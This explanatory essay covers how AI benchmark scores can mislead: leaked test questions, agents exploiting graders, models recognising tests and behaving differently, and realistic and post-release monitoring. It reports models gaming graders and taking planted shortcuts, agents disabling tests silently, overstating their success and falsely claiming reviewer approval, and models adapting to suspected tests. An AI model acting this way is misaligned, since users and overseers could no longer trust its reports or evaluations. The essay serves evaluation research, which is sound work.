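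These problems seem unintentional, and OpenAI published the faults in a benchmark it had created. But a buyer who compared two programming assistants on SWE-bench Verified in late 2025 could not know how many points came from memorisation or faulty tests. Companies kept reporting such scores after they knew of the problem. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included a note about evidence of memorisation with its SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote.

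### Hidden and regularly replaced questions

A hidden test set can keep a score meaningful even when a developer has trained on the public questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. According to a correction, the training data also included the public test puzzles. The reported scores were still meaningful because they came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on.

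Hidden questions can leak, though. A rater that tests a proprietary model over the internet sends each question to the developer's computers. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation avoids this by running models in a closed environment. A partner who helped write the test may also pass it on, and a developer that can submit often enough can learn a little about the questions from its scores alone.

Hidden test material appears to have reached at least one recent model. The programming benchmark Terminal-Bench grades work with tests that the model isn't supposed to see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from those tests, which it had not been given, on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. In an earlier study that the paper cites, the newer model kept following a hidden rule even after the researchers changed the task to contradict it.

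The model could have guessed some of these rules. One task was to write a harmony in the style of Bach, and the model's output included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. But vocal ranges are in music textbooks, so the model could have learned them without having seen the test. It is harder to explain as guessing when a model follows a rule that contradicts the instructions.

Replacing questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, because a leaked question soon stops counting. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates new problems automatically. To check for memorisation, its makers removed parts of questions that could not easily be worked out, such as an answer option, and asked three leading models to fill them in. The models succeeded much less often on the new problems than on existing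 benchmarks.

New questions make it harder to compare results over time. Suppose Heron scored 80% on last year's questions, and its new version scores 78% on this year's. To find out whether the model has improved, the rater can run last year's version on the new questions. If it scores 72%, the new version is six points better. The rater can make this comparison only if the old version is still available.

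Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI's engineers found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro by reading the public ones. If a hidden test had the same share of broken tasks, buyers would have to rely on the rater to notice. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with a private test set, publishes a few examples that it doesn't use for scoring. These show the kind of question used, but not whether the scored questions have correct answers. A rater that replaces its questions can do better by publishing each old set once it is out of use. Outsiders would then find the faults, though late.

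### Doing the task and exploiting the scoring

A model can also get a high score on questions it has never seen by exploiting a weakness in how the benchmark checks answers. This is mainly a problem with agents, which have tools and many steps to find one. Raters can correct for it if they read the records of what the agent did, but the two ways of correcting give different scores.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains examples of both rerunning suspect problems and marking them wrong. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure facts on the web. After the release, Anthropic improved its program for detecting cheating and discovered 11 problems that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked material and ran those problems again. The agents still got eight of them right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all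 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. The program also flagged three more problems in the single-agent results, and Anthropic marked those wrong without running them again.

Rerunning the problems on which a model cheated is fairer to the model, since it might have been able to solve them without a shortcut. But marking them wrong gives developers a stronger reason to prevent shortcuts. A rater could publish the share of tasks on which the model cheated next to its score, so that buyers can see both how capable the model is and how far they can trust its work.

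Cheating is much more common in tests designed to elicit it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports early results from a benchmark of tasks with a planted shortcut. Claude Opus 5.5 took the shortcut in about 30% of attempts and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 in about 10%. These rates allow a comparison between models, but they don't indicate how often the models cheat on ordinary work, where most tasks have no such shortcut.

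Similarly, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks, according to an industry report covered in December in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). This helps ratings, because scores contain fewer unearned points when models cheat less.

A model could appear to cheat less because it has become better at recognising tests for cheating. Peralice first thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem, then read Fable 5.2's work more closely and found that it had sometimes misreported the numbers in its own solutions. Fable 5.2 also still exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary benchmark task. Peralice tentatively concludes that the model exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly on planted shortcuts that are easy to recognise.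 The work took only a couple of days, so larger studies may well change this conclusion.

Developers don't usually want their models to cheat, since customers need working software. But they often train agents by rewarding work that passes an automatic check, which also rewards tricks that fool the check. The models come closer than their developers to intending to cheat. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports real programming sessions in which agents wrote in their reasoning that they shouldn't disable a test, then disabled it without telling the user.

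### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asking which were which. If one transcript of each kind were picked at random, the weakest models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

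Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Standard tests are even easier to recognise than these figures suggest. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a study at OpenAI in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues collected records of GPT-5.2's behaviour in several well-known tests and in real conversations, then showed them to fresh copies of the model. The table covers two groups of tests that look for scheming and for cheating. The last column gives results for the team's more realistic test, built from real conversations.

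| | Scheming and cheating tests | Real conversations | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy classifies the record as a test when asked | Almost 100% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 27% | 0.018% | 0.007% |
| The model reasons about how it is overseen or graded | 62% to 76% | 0.12% | 0.08% |

The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. A rater may therefore be able to make a test much harder to recognise by changing its format.

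The first two rows measure different things. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but it seldom raised the subject unprompted. A model that never considers whether it is being tested has no reason to change its behaviour, even if it would answer correctly when asked. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning gives only a minimum for how often it recognises tests.

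### When recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts a model's rating only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose Heron gives forbidden answers to 0.5% of requests when it suspects a test and to 3% when it doesn't. It recognises 99% of tests and wrongly suspects 5% of real conversations. Its violation rate on the test is about 0.53%, which earns an A from a laboratory that requires a rate below 1% for that grade. With real users the rate is about 2.9%, which would earn a B.

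Models can also behave worse in a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real work. A rating based on those tests would have made the models look less safe than they were.

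Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the agents were told. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was meant to measure substantially improved the results if the statement was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real work was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Suppose Heron finds a locked folder during a test. If it thinks the tester wants to see persistence, it may try to get around the lock, whereas with a real customer it would stop and ask.

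Peralice's experiment seems to contradict this. Telling the model in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on one task from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may be another case of a model responding to the purpose of a test. Another possible explanation is that the newest models differ from the six that OpenAI studied. Telling Fable 5.2 only that it was being tested, with no hint of the purpose, would help to separate these explanations.

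Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts. Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the published results don't show whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers need the size and direction of the effect to know how far to adjust the audit's result.

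OpenAI stated in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI had already acknowledged that such awareness had influenced the results of some alignment tests. At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

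Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect a test, but there is no sign that an AI developer has done the same. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being observed. Models probably become able to recognise tests as their general ability improves, since a model that understands its situation well will notice when a scenario is implausible. It is harder to say whether a model that then behaves better intends to deceive the tester. It may be trying to look good, or it may have worked out what the task requires, as a person does when reading an exam question.

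A model that recognises a test can behave better or worse on it than with real users. A rater who marked down every such model would therefore penalise some that behave just as well, or better, outside the test.

### Audit trails for scores

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail, a record of how far each score can be trusted. It would list what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, and what the rater did about leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the audit trail would also give a separate score for that part.

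The parts of this proposal that researchers have tried were useful. OpenAI's audit exposed the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and a second score that gave no credit for leaked questions put ERNIE last instead of first. But OpenAI did not publish which tasks it had judged to be broken, so other people can't recalculate old scores with those tasks removed. Nobody appears to have tested whether buyers make better choices when they have an audit trail.

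The proposal would also cover companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders currently can't check. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on a programming test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but didn't disclose what was in the test. Because outsiders can't check these benchmarks, a developer could also test several versions of a model on its own benchmark and publish only the best result without readers knowing.

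Raters need tests that look like real use, because an audit trail can't show how a model would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the test.

### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues' realistic test starts with recent conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how often the new model misbehaves. The researchers use that count to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, then check the forecast by applying the same grader to real conversations with the released model.

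For GPT-5.4, a realistic test was used to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before the real figures were examined. It was good at predicting large changes. Across several releases, it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts in 13 cases where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The realistic test correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

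The forecasts were less impressive when little had changed. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, they were no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test's software and the real product, which they can probably fix.

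Agents are harder to test in this way because they change files and call other services, so an unreleased model can't safely repeat a real task on a company's live systems. The OpenAI team instead had another model imitate those systems' responses, using the original code and records of earlier responses. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from imitations. It mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model didn't have the code and records.

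An outside rater without access to a developer's private conversations could use public ones. The team repeated the experiment with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour 64% of the time. That is better than chance but not accurate enough to support a ranking, at least among models that behave as similarly as these did.

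Realistic tests are also poor at finding rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a test of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. Raters still need artificial tests for such dangers, even if models recognise the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models can tell tests from real use.

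### Monitoring after release

The most direct way to check a rating is to observe the model in real use. Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, studied 8,600 real sessions with programming agents, taken from a public collection and from Transluce's own staff. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously overstated its success. One reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. In another 2% or so, agents evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved a change.

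With 8,600 sessions, the random error in a rate of 2% is about 0.3 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether these sessions resemble other people's. Programmers who share their work publicly may give their agents different tasks, or supervise them more closely, than a bank or a hospital would. The sessions also involved a mixture of agents, so the overall rate doesn't measure the behaviour of any one model.

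Monitoring can show when a test has stopped predicting real behaviour, though it comes too late to prevent the first harm and works only if someone can recognise a failure in the record. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun directly tracking the gap between its safety tests and real use. If developers gave raters such figures, or let them examine a random sample of conversations, a rater could publish the gap next to the grade. Heron's buyers would then see both the 0.53% from the test and the 2.9% from ordinary use.
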